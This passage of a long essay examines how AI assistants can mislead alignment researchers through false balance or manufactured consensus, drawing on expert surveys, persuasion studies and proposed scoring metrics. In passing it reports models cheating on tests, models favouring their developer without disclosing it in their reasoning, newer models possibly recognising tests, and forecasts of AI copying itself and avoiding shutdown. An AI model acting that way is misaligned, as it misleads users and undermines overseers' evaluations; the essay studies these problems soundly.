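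Benchmarks favour tasks with answers that a computer can check, so measured progress could be rapid while models improve much more slowly at ordinary work. Naam argues something like this about AI research, though he also expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of nearly any other technology. His view is compatible with the index, even though the index refutes the claim that progress has stalled.

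### What the surveys measured

Surveys can show how opinion divides among researchers more widely, which public disagreements between prominent people don't. The largest is by AI Impacts, a research group that in 2023 questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The group asked a random subset of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047.

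AI Impacts also asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI systems, the median was 10%. Logically, it should have been no higher than 5%, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster.

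Another question was close to the dispute about acceleration. Respondents considered the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A majority gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the question assumes that AI already does nearly all research, and much of the current dispute is about whether the feedback loop can reach that point.

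The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026, along with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

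In an earlier study, in 2023, FRI tried to find out why people disagree so much about the danger. It had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks discussing the subject and looking for the cruxes of their disagreement. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

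The most useful crux FRI found was whether independent evaluators would establish by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only a small part of the gap between the sceptics and the worried group. The two groups were much closer on a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. The sceptics gave these a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon powerful AI will arrive and how quickly it could cause a disaster.

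Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about common arguments on AI safety. They fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. This is close to the division over whether an AI that cheats is a tool that needs repair or an agent that may be pursuing something. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

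| Survey | Who answered | What they forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Published AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Published AI researchers | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |
| FRI, 2026 | AI experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| FRI, 2026 | Superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |
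| FRI, 2023 | 11 worried participants | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median 20% |
| FRI, 2023 | 11 sceptics | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median 0.12% |

### Why the numbers can't be pooled

The table gives 2047 for both AI researchers and superforecasters, but the two groups answered different questions almost three years apart, so the matching year doesn't show that they agree. AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, and required machines to be cheaper than people. FRI excluded occupations that are mainly physical and asked for the year AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives this century.

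That condition makes a large difference. If there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The unconditional median would be later than 2050. (This is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions don't necessarily come from the same person.)

The wording of a question can matter even more than the choice of experts. AI Impacts randomly divided researchers into groups, asking some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The resulting dates were 69 years apart, even though machines that could do every task could presumably also do every occupation. Any average of such numbers would depend mostly on how many surveys had used each wording.

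It's also unclear whose opinion should count. People who publish at AI conferences know how to build models, but many have never studied long-term forecasting or AI risk. Superforecasters have good records, but mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two, and they may know little about machine learning. Alignment researchers have thought most about the risk, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. In FRI's 2023 study, most of the sceptics were superforecasters and most of the worried participants were AI specialists, so the choice of which experts to ask would almost have determined the answer.

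Field found that only 21% of the experts he surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or people who find the subject unconvincing may not bother to learn its vocabulary. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations, and they have opposite implications for how much weight the unconcerned experts' views deserve.

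None of these surveys asked alignment researchers specifically whether AI progress will become self-sustaining or what cheating on tests implies. Both questions are still disputed in public, but nobody knows whether alignment researchers split 50 to 50 or 80 to 20 on them, so an assistant that gave a percentage would be making it up.

AI developers take part in these disputes and also supply much of the evidence, which further complicates matters. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when it invited METR in. A company might gain from appearing to have AI that builds better AI, but that could also bring regulation that slows the company down. Amodei now wants such regulation, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

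Outside evaluators help, but the companies they assess can limit what they publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says the details could show other companies how to go faster. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions in METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information, although METR says none were changed.

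METR sometimes disagrees with the companies it examines. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, METR is not neutral in the wider debate. Cunningham, who led the economic study of self-sustaining acceleration, works there, as does one of his co-authors. That study, METR's note about it and METR's report on Anthropic therefore shouldn't be counted as three independent opinions.

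## How would each failure mislead an alignment researcher?

Apparently nobody has published a test of how accurately assistants describe disputes among alignment researchers. The consequences described here are therefore inferences from tests on other topics and from experiments on how people respond to AI advice.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on arguments about AI safety, though its aim is different. It compares human and language model ratings of 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, philosophy and politics. One position is an argument that claims to derive a moral duty from purely factual premises. Three human raters scored an objection to it between 0 and 0.1 out of 1 for strength, but Claude Opus 4 gave the same objection 0.9. This was one of the model's largest mistakes, and newer models may do better. Still,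 an assistant that can't tell a very weak objection from a good one could easily present a well-supported position as if it had a serious rival.

### Cheating and what it implies

Suppose a researcher planning her next year of work asks an assistant about questions outside her specialty. Whether models cheat on tests is a settled question, but the assistant might give a falsely balanced answer and tell her that some researchers report cheating while others attribute the reports to unusual tests. She would probably try to find out first whether cheating really happens, and might read one demonstration after another or pay for a new one. In the meantime, she would have little reason to distrust a benchmark score, even one as unreliable as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

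An assistant that says models cheat on tests is right, but it can go wrong by adding a conclusion that researchers dispute. "Models cheat on tests, which shows that they pursue goals of their own" makes the inference sound as well established as the observation. "Models cheat on tests, a bug that better tests will fix" does the same for the opposite view. A researcher who checks the first half of either sentence will find plenty of support for it, and may then trust the second half too.

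The first version might lead her to fund work on containing hostile systems, and the second to fund better tests and drop the study of models' internals. Either way, she would see little point in more experiments like Anthropic's on whether a model that learns to cheat also misbehaves in other ways, because she wouldn't know that the question is still open.

### Progress and acceleration

Suppose an assistant gave equal space to the refuted claim that measured AI progress has stalled and to the evidence against it. Planning for models about as capable as today's would then seem reasonable to a researcher. She might spend two years building a test out of tasks that are hard for current models, and finish it when those tasks are no longer hard for models. An answer that reported the progress accurately could also go too far by adding, as if it followed, that models will soon do research without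 people.

An assistant might report only that Naam and Cunningham's group agree that self-sustaining acceleration probably hasn't begun. The researcher could then drop every project that makes sense only if powerful AI arrives soon, without learning that Cunningham's group thinks the threshold may be close. If the assistant instead said that recursive self-improvement has begun, she could abandon a five-year theoretical project because it would finish too late.

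Giving both views is appropriate here, but the account shouldn't make them seem to disagree about whether acceleration has already begun. If it does, a researcher might read a lot about what "recursive self-improvement" means and very little about bottlenecks, which are more likely to be the main point of disagreement.

### A forecast that matches neither camp

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. An assistant that averaged the two would report about 10%, which doesn't represent either group's view because it is half the worried group's figure and more than 80 times the sceptics'.

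The 10% average also isn't a neutral midpoint, because a funder who believed it would probably act much like one who believed 20% and very differently from one who believed 0.12%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures' product, is about 1.5%. The choice between two ordinary ways of averaging therefore changes the answer more than sixfold, and a reader who sees only the result can't tell that anyone made a choice.

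An average can also make a divided group look undecided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. The midpoint is about 55%, which makes the experts sound unsure, although many leaned clearly one way or the other.

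If the researcher needs a single probability for a calculation and has no reason to trust one camp more than another, an average may be the best she can do. But she can't learn from it what the camps disagree about or which evidence would change their minds.

Models put existential risk from AI at about 10% when asked for their own estimate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts survey question about human extinction or disempowerment.

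| | Median | Middle 90% of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers (2023) | 5% | 0% to 70% | 23.0 points |
| 241 models (2026) | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 4.6 points |

Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist among people. Consulting several assistants would probably strengthen this impression, especially since the newer half of the models agreed more closely than the older half. But the models probably didn't reach their estimates independently. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the estimates plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

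The models also had to choose the most likely cause of such a disaster. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of their answers, and malicious use almost none. Because the question allowed only one choice, a model that rated loss of control slightly more likely than the alternatives would give the same answer as one that had ruled them out. A funder who overlooked this could conclude that misuse hardly matters.

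Kauk asked for the models' own estimates in a fixed format, with no web access. A model that answers 10% might describe the split among researchers well if someone asked about it. The study shows what a person learns by asking the simplest version of the question.

### The value of settling a question

Both errors can make the wrong question seem worth investigating. Suppose the researcher must choose between two plans. One is right if the answer to some question is yes, the other is right if it's no, and the wrong plan loses *L*, which could be money or weeks of work. Let *p* be the probability of yes. Without further evidence, she should follow the likelier answer, which is wrong with a probability of *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. Learning the true answer would save her that expected loss, so settling the question is worth at most

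$$V = L \times \min(p,\ 1-p)$$

Now treat the share of experts who say yes as the probability of yes.

| Actual split | Split the answer suggests | Real value of settling it | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 50 to 50 (false balance) | 0.05*L* | 0.50*L* |
| 55 to 45 | 95 to 5 (manufactured consensus) | 0.45*L* | 0.05*L* |

Settling the 55-to-45 question is worth nine times as much as settling the 95-to-5 one, but a researcher who gets both misleading answers will think it is worth a tenth as much.

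Suppose *L* is 50 weeks of work for each question, and a ten-week experiment would settle either one, but she has time for only one experiment. Settling the 55-to-45 question would save her 22.5 weeks on average, a net gain of 12.5. Settling the 95-to-5 question would save only 2.5 weeks, a net loss of 7.5. The two misleading answers would make the first saving look like 2.5 weeks and the second like 25. She would therefore run the experiment on the 95-to-5 question and end up, on average, 20 weeks worse off than if she had run the other one.

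If she has no time for an experiment, only false balance hurts her. Manufactured consensus leads her to follow the majority, which she would also have done if she had known the split was 55 to 45. False balance gives her no reason to prefer either plan, and if she picks one at random, her expected loss on the 95-to-5 question rises from 0.05*L* to 0.50*L*.

All of this depends on reading shares of opinion as probabilities, which is often wrong. If each of the 95 experts has overwhelming evidence, the chance that they are mistaken could be far below 5%. If they all rely on the same flawed study, it could be much higher. The two splits are illustrations, not estimates for the questions above.

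The calculation also assumes that both mistakes are equally harmful, which is a poor assumption when one of them could be a catastrophe. If wrongly dismissing the 5% would cause a loss of 10*L* rather than *L*, settling the question would be worth up to 0.05 × 10*L*, or 0.50*L*, the same as it appeared to be worth under false balance. A researcher may therefore have good reason to investigate an unlikely danger, but her reason should be the stakes, not a belief that experts are evenly split.

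*V* is an upper limit, because few experiments settle a question completely. An experiment that could only move her from 55% to between 52% and 60% would not change her plan, so in this model it would be worth nothing. The question has to be a crux for her, and the experiment has to be able to resolve it.

### Which error is easier to notice?

A falsely balanced answer at least includes the weak position, so an alignment researcher can check it. If an assistant claims that some researchers think measured progress has stalled, she can look up Epoch's index in a few minutes. If the assistant omits a position, she has no claim, author or paper to look up.

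Some omissions are easy to spot. Most people know that others disagree about the death penalty, so they would notice if an answer gave only one side. The phrase "most researchers" implies that some think otherwise. Two assistants may also take opposite sides, as they did on school uniforms, which shows a reader who consults both that the question is disputed.

An alignment researcher would probably notice if an account of AI risk left out Yudkowsky, but she would be less likely to notice if an account of acceleration left out Garicano and Imas, who estimate that new ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Omissions are therefore hardest to detect on technical questions outside her specialty, where she most needs an assistant.

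An alignment researcher may not recognise that a position is weak even when an AI account names it. She can easily confirm that somebody holds the view, but she needs some knowledge of the field to judge how much support it has. A search for a fringe theory will often lead to the people who believe it. The non-physicists who helped test GPT-5.1 on fringe physics papers couldn't tell the bad answers from the good ones. False balance gives her somewhere to start checking, though she may still reach the wrong conclusion.

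*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice slanted answers about unfamiliar subjects. In the experiment, 299 Americans discussed obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, with a version of GPT-3.5 that secretly leaned liberal, leaned conservative or stayed neutral. Most began by asking what the topic was, much as a researcher might. Only about 54% of those who talked to a slanted model recognised that it was biased, even though its instructions made the slant quite strong.

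### Do assistants change what people believe?

The slanted models also changed people's opinions, sometimes against their own party's usual position. In a second task, dividing a city budget, Democrats who consulted the conservative model raised spending on veterans by an average of 5.5 percentage points and cut education by 5.7. The slanted models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different aspects of the choice, such as public safety or equality. An assistant could shift a researcher's priorities in a similar way if it discussed only some of the considerations. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) also warns that small choices about which facts and perspectives to present can together have considerable influence.

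People who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't, although Fisher and colleagues caution that the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Explicit warnings seem to work better. In a British experiment with 1,500 people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. One version of the warning quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take. But an assistant that leaves out a position by accident has no such instructions to disclose.

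*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot changed participants' moral judgments, and that the changes persisted. Participants found this chatbot about as convincing as a neutral one, so they apparently didn't realise how much it had affected them.

A balanced answer may change fewer minds than one that disagrees with the reader. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that opposed it, compared with 31% after talking to a balanced one. The study had only 83 participants, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. If the same holds for factual questions, a researcher who mistakenly believes that progress has stalled will be more likely to keep that belief after a falsely balanced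 answer than after a plain correction.

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss puzzles in physics, logic and probability with either a helpful model, which always argued for the right answer, or an unhelpful one, which always argued for a wrong answer. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

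An alignment researcher is usually in the second situation. If an assistant misrepresents the dispute about acceleration, nothing will happen next week to correct her, and if it leaves out a position, she may never find out.

### Does expertise protect?

Expertise probably helps people resist an AI's influence a little. Fisher's participants who said they knew more than most people about AI were less influenced in some comparisons, but the evidence is weak and doesn't show that their knowledge was the reason. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment advice, people with less expertise felt considerably more influenced by the AI than people with more. They also moved further towards its recommendations, but that difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Experts may therefore overestimate how well they resist.

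Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which novices relied too much on AI and experts too little. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis. A senior alignment researcher could likewise dismiss an AI's accurate statement that most of her colleagues disagree with her.

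An alignment researcher's expertise is also narrow. Someone who studies the internal workings of models may know no more than a journalist about the economics of research. Even insiders can be unsure how opinion in their own field is divided. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that people its organisers had talked to held "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stood. If a researcher checks an assistant's account against her own impression of the field, both might be guesses.

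### When the developer has a stake

Some disputes about AI concern the company that made the assistant. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) showed models a post by Gary Marcus arguing that language models are not the road to AGI, then asked how likely any company was to reach AGI with them. The post ended by tagging an AI company, which should not have affected the answer. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave answers more favourable to language models when the tagged company was Anthropic, and mostly didn't mention the influence in their reasoning. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so they warn against using the results to rank companies.

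They describe the biases they found as often small. By the formula above, moving an estimate by five percentage points changes the apparent value of settling a question by at most 0.05*L*, while presenting a 55-to-45 split as 95 to 5 changes it by 0.40*L*. A slight preference for the developer therefore usually matters much less than leaving out a position.

The bias may matter more when a researcher asks about a company's conduct. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models graded how favourable each answer was, and Finke and Casper calculated how much more favourable each company's models were to their maker than to the other companies. A score of 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about their maker and entirely unfavourable ones about the others.

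| Company | Partiality towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | no clear evidence |

A model that favours its maker could create false balance by giving a weak defence of the company the same standing as a well-documented criticism. It could also manufacture consensus by treating a question as settled when critics still have a case. The researcher couldn't detect this bias from one answer, because the differences appear only across many. At all four companies whose models showed this bias, the newest models were the least partial. This may be real improvement, or the models may have recognised the test.

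Models may also favour AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to recommend options in several fields repeatedly ranked AI first. This bias could affect their advice on whether to hand alignment research over to AI agents, which is disputed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that doing so could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. One reason is that copies of a model share the same training and may make the same mistakes. A researcher whose assistant omitted this objection could fund automation believing that only engineering problems remained.

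### When answers become training data

When researchers make different mistakes about which questions are open, somebody will probably still work on a neglected one. But if they all rely on the same assistant, they may all drop it at the same time. They will then write less about it in their papers and reviews, and later models will learn from those papers.

Peterson calls the wider process "knowledge collapse", a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a loop in which models tend to give the most typical ideas in their training data, people who use them write about those ideas, and that writing enters the next model's training data. Suppose 45% of the literature supports a position, and each round of model-assisted reviews halves the position's share. After three rounds, its share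 would be below 6%, even if no researcher had changed her mind.

False balance could persist in the same way. If reviewers keep writing that some people believe progress has stalled, a later model may learn that the claim is still disputed.

Retrieval can shorten the loop, since a new article can affect an assistant's answers as soon as a search finds it. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found in simulations that models' responses collapse when the models retrieve their own writing. Filtering out AI-written text wouldn't fully solve this, because a person might ask an assistant for the main positions in a dispute and then write an article herself based on the assistant's list.

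How far this has gone is uncertain. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises a recent economic model of knowledge collapse for assuming that AI can't produce general knowledge, and for depending on how much less effort people make when AI is available, which nobody has measured. It does cite a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. But people can share less without their range of opinion narrowing.

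People can also correct what they learn from a model. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) simulates people learning from an AI that is itself learning from them. At first, easy copying left the population no better off, but this changed when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed. To do this, they have to notice the failure. According to Bowkis and colleagues, alignment research lacks safe feedback of this kind, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous model.

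## How can an answer avoid one failure without committing the other?

Telling an assistant to include more views would improve its answer about self-sustaining acceleration, but it would also make the assistant look for someone who denies that models cheat on tests. Telling it to state the consensus would prevent that search but make its answer about acceleration worse.

The instruction therefore has to depend on the question. An assistant has to work out whether the question is settled, in dispute or about values before choosing how to answer. Classifying the question is the harder step, and an assistant can get it wrong just as a reporter can put a question in the wrong one of Hallin's spheres. The assistant can limit the harm from a mistake by telling the reader why it considers the question settled or open. Agreement among three surveys of climate scientists, for example, deserves more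 trust than agreement among most of the pages in a search.

### A test with three kinds of question

A test of whether an assistant judges this well has to mix settled questions, live disputes and value questions without labelling them. If the test contained only live disputes, an assistant could do well by always giving both sides. Ideally, each topic would include all three kinds of question, so that an assistant couldn't pass just by learning that climate science is settled and AI is controversial.

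| Topic | Settled question | Live dispute | Value question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Is the planet warming? | How fast is it warming now? | How much should people today pay to protect people not yet born? |
| AI | Do models sometimes cheat on tests? | Will AI-driven acceleration sustain itself? | How much risk is it right to accept for a medical breakthrough? |

For the settled questions and live disputes, the testers could show each answer to people who don't know the subject and ask them to guess how many of 100 qualified people hold each position. A control group would guess without reading an answer, to show how much reading one changes the guesses. Counting the sentences on each side would be quicker, but it may not show what readers take from an answer, since Koehler's participants misjudged agreement even when they saw an exact count of experts. On value questions, a headcount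 of experts means little, so the testers could instead ask people on each side whether they approve of the answer, as Stray does.

The answer key should be dated. In early 2020, for example, testers might well have listed the natural origin of COVID-19 as settled and then marked down the assistants that described the question most accurately.

### Scoring both errors

A single number can show which error an answer makes. No published benchmark uses the following score, which is only an illustration. It relies on entropy, a measure of how evenly opinion divides:

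$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad E = H(q) - H(p)$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of qualified people who hold position *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the share a reader would guess from the answer. With two positions, *H* is 0 bits when everyone agrees and 1 bit when opinion splits evenly. A positive *E* means the answer makes opinion look more evenly divided than it is, as false balance does, and a negative *E* means it makes opinion look less divided, as manufactured consensus does.

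A 95-to-5 split has an entropy of 0.286 bits. An answer that conveys it as 50 to 50 has an error of 1 − 0.286, or about +0.71. A 55-to-45 split has an entropy of 0.993 bits. An answer that conveys it as 95 to 5 has an error of 0.286 − 0.993, or about −0.71.

However, *E* misses a serious kind of mistake. Suppose 95% of experts say yes and the answer convinces readers that 95% say no. The conveyed split is exactly as lopsided as the real one, so *E* is 0. To catch this, the testers also need the distance between the two divisions:

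$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |q_i - p_i|$$

*D* is the share of experts that a reader has assigned to the wrong position.

| Real split | Split the answer conveys | *E* (bits) | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 50 to 50 | +0.71 | 0.45 |
| 55 to 45 | 95 to 5 | −0.71 | 0.40 |
| 95 to 5 | 5 to 95 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 55 to 45 | 50 to 50 | +0.01 | 0.05 |
| 40, 30 and 30 | 50, 50 and 0 | −0.57 | 0.30 |

The last row shows an answer that looks perfectly balanced but leaves out a third position, and *E* is correctly negative. The testers shouldn't average *E* across questions, because an assistant that made both errors equally often would score near zero.

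Neither number is useful unless the testers know how opinion is actually divided. Nobody has polled alignment researchers about self-sustaining acceleration. If the testers assumed that opinion was split 50 to 50 when it was really 80 to 20, an answer that conveyed the true split would have an *E* of −0.28 and look like manufactured consensus. When no poll exists, they can check only whether an answer includes the main positions, describes them properly, and says that nobody has measured the split. Several existing standards can help with parts of this.

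### Wikipedia's rule on due weight

Wikipedia asks its editors to cover each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of how many editors or members of the public hold it. An editor can give a view too much weight by writing about it at too much length, placing it near the top, or describing it in unusual detail. Wikipedia also asks editors to state uncontested facts directly, without attributing them to somebody as if they were opinions.

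In 2003, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested a rough way to apply the rule. If most experts hold a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should easily name prominent supporters. A view held by only a tiny minority generally belongs only in an article about that view.

Stray describes maximum equal approval as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's policy, but Wikipedia doesn't require both sides to approve. Its article on the Earth gives almost no space to the view that the Earth is flat, whether or not people who hold that view approve.

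Due weight is a good defence against false balance, but it can manufacture consensus when a dissenting view is new, because Wales would leave out a tiny minority's view even if someone could prove it. In early 2020, an editor who followed the most prominent newspapers and journals would probably have given a laboratory origin of COVID-19 very little weight. An encyclopedia can wait until established sources cover a new view, but an alignment researcher may need to hear about an objection long before it reaches a reference work. Much of the debate in her field also happens in blog posts and company reports, and it's often unclear which of those count as reliable.

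### The ideological Turing test

An answer can give a view the right amount of space and still describe it inaccurately. One check is whether people who hold the view would recognise the description as theirs. In the Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version on Econlib (2011), after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives couldn't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then try to pass as a libertarian among libertarians.

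According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic uses Claude's system prompt to ask it to be able to pass this test when a user wants an opposing view explained.

The test can catch a form of manufactured consensus in which an answer mentions the dissenters but gives them an argument they would not make. If an assistant wrote that Naam doubts an intelligence explosion because he thinks AI is barely improving, people who share his view would reject the description, since he expects AI to improve very quickly by ordinary standards.

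Passing Caplan's test may require less understanding than he hoped. *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* asked members of both parties to write 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans, with some pretending to belong to the other party. Both sides imitated the other convincingly, but 100 words leave room for little more than familiar slogans.

Style also affects whether a writer passes an ideological Turing test. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried to write as a liberal, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he attributes this partly to leaving out the aggressive rhetoric that many real liberals use against libertarians. His readers also knew in advance that he was pretending. An assistant could have the opposite problem and pass because it gets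 the tone right. In *Argument Collapse*, a model that wrote as several different people still gave mostly the same reasons for each.

In *The ideological turing test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned the idea into an experiment with 1,200 people on opposite sides of three British controversies. They wanted to measure how accurately people represent their opponents' arguments. That accuracy is closer to what a reader needs from an assistant than the ability to fool a judge.

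On a settled question, the test can easily lead to false balance. An assistant could give a polished account of the belief that vaccines cause autism, and people who hold that belief would accept the account as their own. The test doesn't measure whether the belief is true. Caplan treated passing as a sign that a person is objective, not as support for the position explained. He argued that a position is less likely to be right if someone who can explain it correctly still rejects it.

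### OvertonScore

The Overton window is the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the term "Overton pluralism" for models that present the full range of reasonable answers to a question. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues measure this with OvertonScore, the share of the viewpoints on a question that an answer represents.

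To identify the viewpoints, the researchers had 1,208 participants, who were representative of the US population, vote on whether they agreed with various statements, then grouped people by how they had voted. Participants also rated how well answers from eight models represented their own view. An answer gets credit for a viewpoint if the people who hold it feel represented.

Suppose a question has five viewpoints, held by 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of people. An answer that represents only the two most common viewpoints gets 2 out of 5, or 0.4. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a weighted score, which weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it, and the same answer would get 0.8.

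Across 60 questions, the models' average coverage scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 scoring highest. The eight models combined reached only 0.69, or 0.77 when views were weighted by popularity, so someone who read all eight answers to each question would still have missed some views. Weighted scores were generally higher than unweighted ones, which means the models tended to cover popular views and omit rarer ones.

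Looking neutral and representing many views can conflict. On a set of political questions, o4-mini represented the most views of the eight models tested, although an earlier study had ranked it the second most slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation (−0.41) between neutrality and OvertonScore, a measure of how widely a model represents different views. This may be because an answer can avoid seeming slanted by saying very little.

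Surveying people for every new model is slow, so the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the participants' ratings. Overall, the predictions ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But in one comparison on the political questions, the predictions put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people's ratings put it seventh of eight. A developer who relied only on the predictions could pick the wrong model.

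OvertonScore measures the kind of omission that produces manufactured consensus. It would probably have given a low score to the five essays that all recommended moderate cleanliness, since most of the human writers had argued something else. But it doesn't penalize false balance. Stray and colleagues point out that adding another perspective always raises the score, even though a longer answer is harder to read and one group's view may put another group off. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns that a badly defined Overton window can lead to false balance.

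A representative sample of Americans would include people with mistaken beliefs about a settled question, and an answer could score higher by making them feel represented. The weighted version would have the same problem, because it weights views by their popularity with the public. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to training. If developers reward this kind of coverage on every question, including settled ones, they will probably teach their models false balance.

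### Separating facts from values

An assistant can also split a question into its factual and moral parts. If asked about a carbon tax, it could say how sure economists are about the effect on emissions, then explain which policy suits someone who cares most about household bills today and which suits someone who cares most about future generations. This lets it state the facts firmly without choosing the reader's values.

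Treating the warming and the tax as separate questions helps with both failures. Disagreement about the tax then doesn't make the warming itself look doubtful, and readers don't mistake agreement about the warming for agreement about policy, as the Boykoffs arguably did.

Even an assistant that correctly separates facts from values can be wrong about whether the facts are settled. An assistant can also mistake a factual dispute for a difference in values. For example, it might tell a researcher that people disagree about AI risk because some are more cautious than others. But the worried group and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study were forecasting the same event, so their differing estimates can't both be right. A researcher who attributed the gap to temperament would have no reason to look for evidence that might close it.

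Some questions are hard to split into matters of fact and matters of value. Whether a new model is safe enough to release depends on how likely it is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be, and how much risk people ought to accept. An assistant should at least say which of these it is answering.

### A model answer

Suppose that an alignment researcher asks whether AI progress will become self-sustaining. A good answer might read like this:

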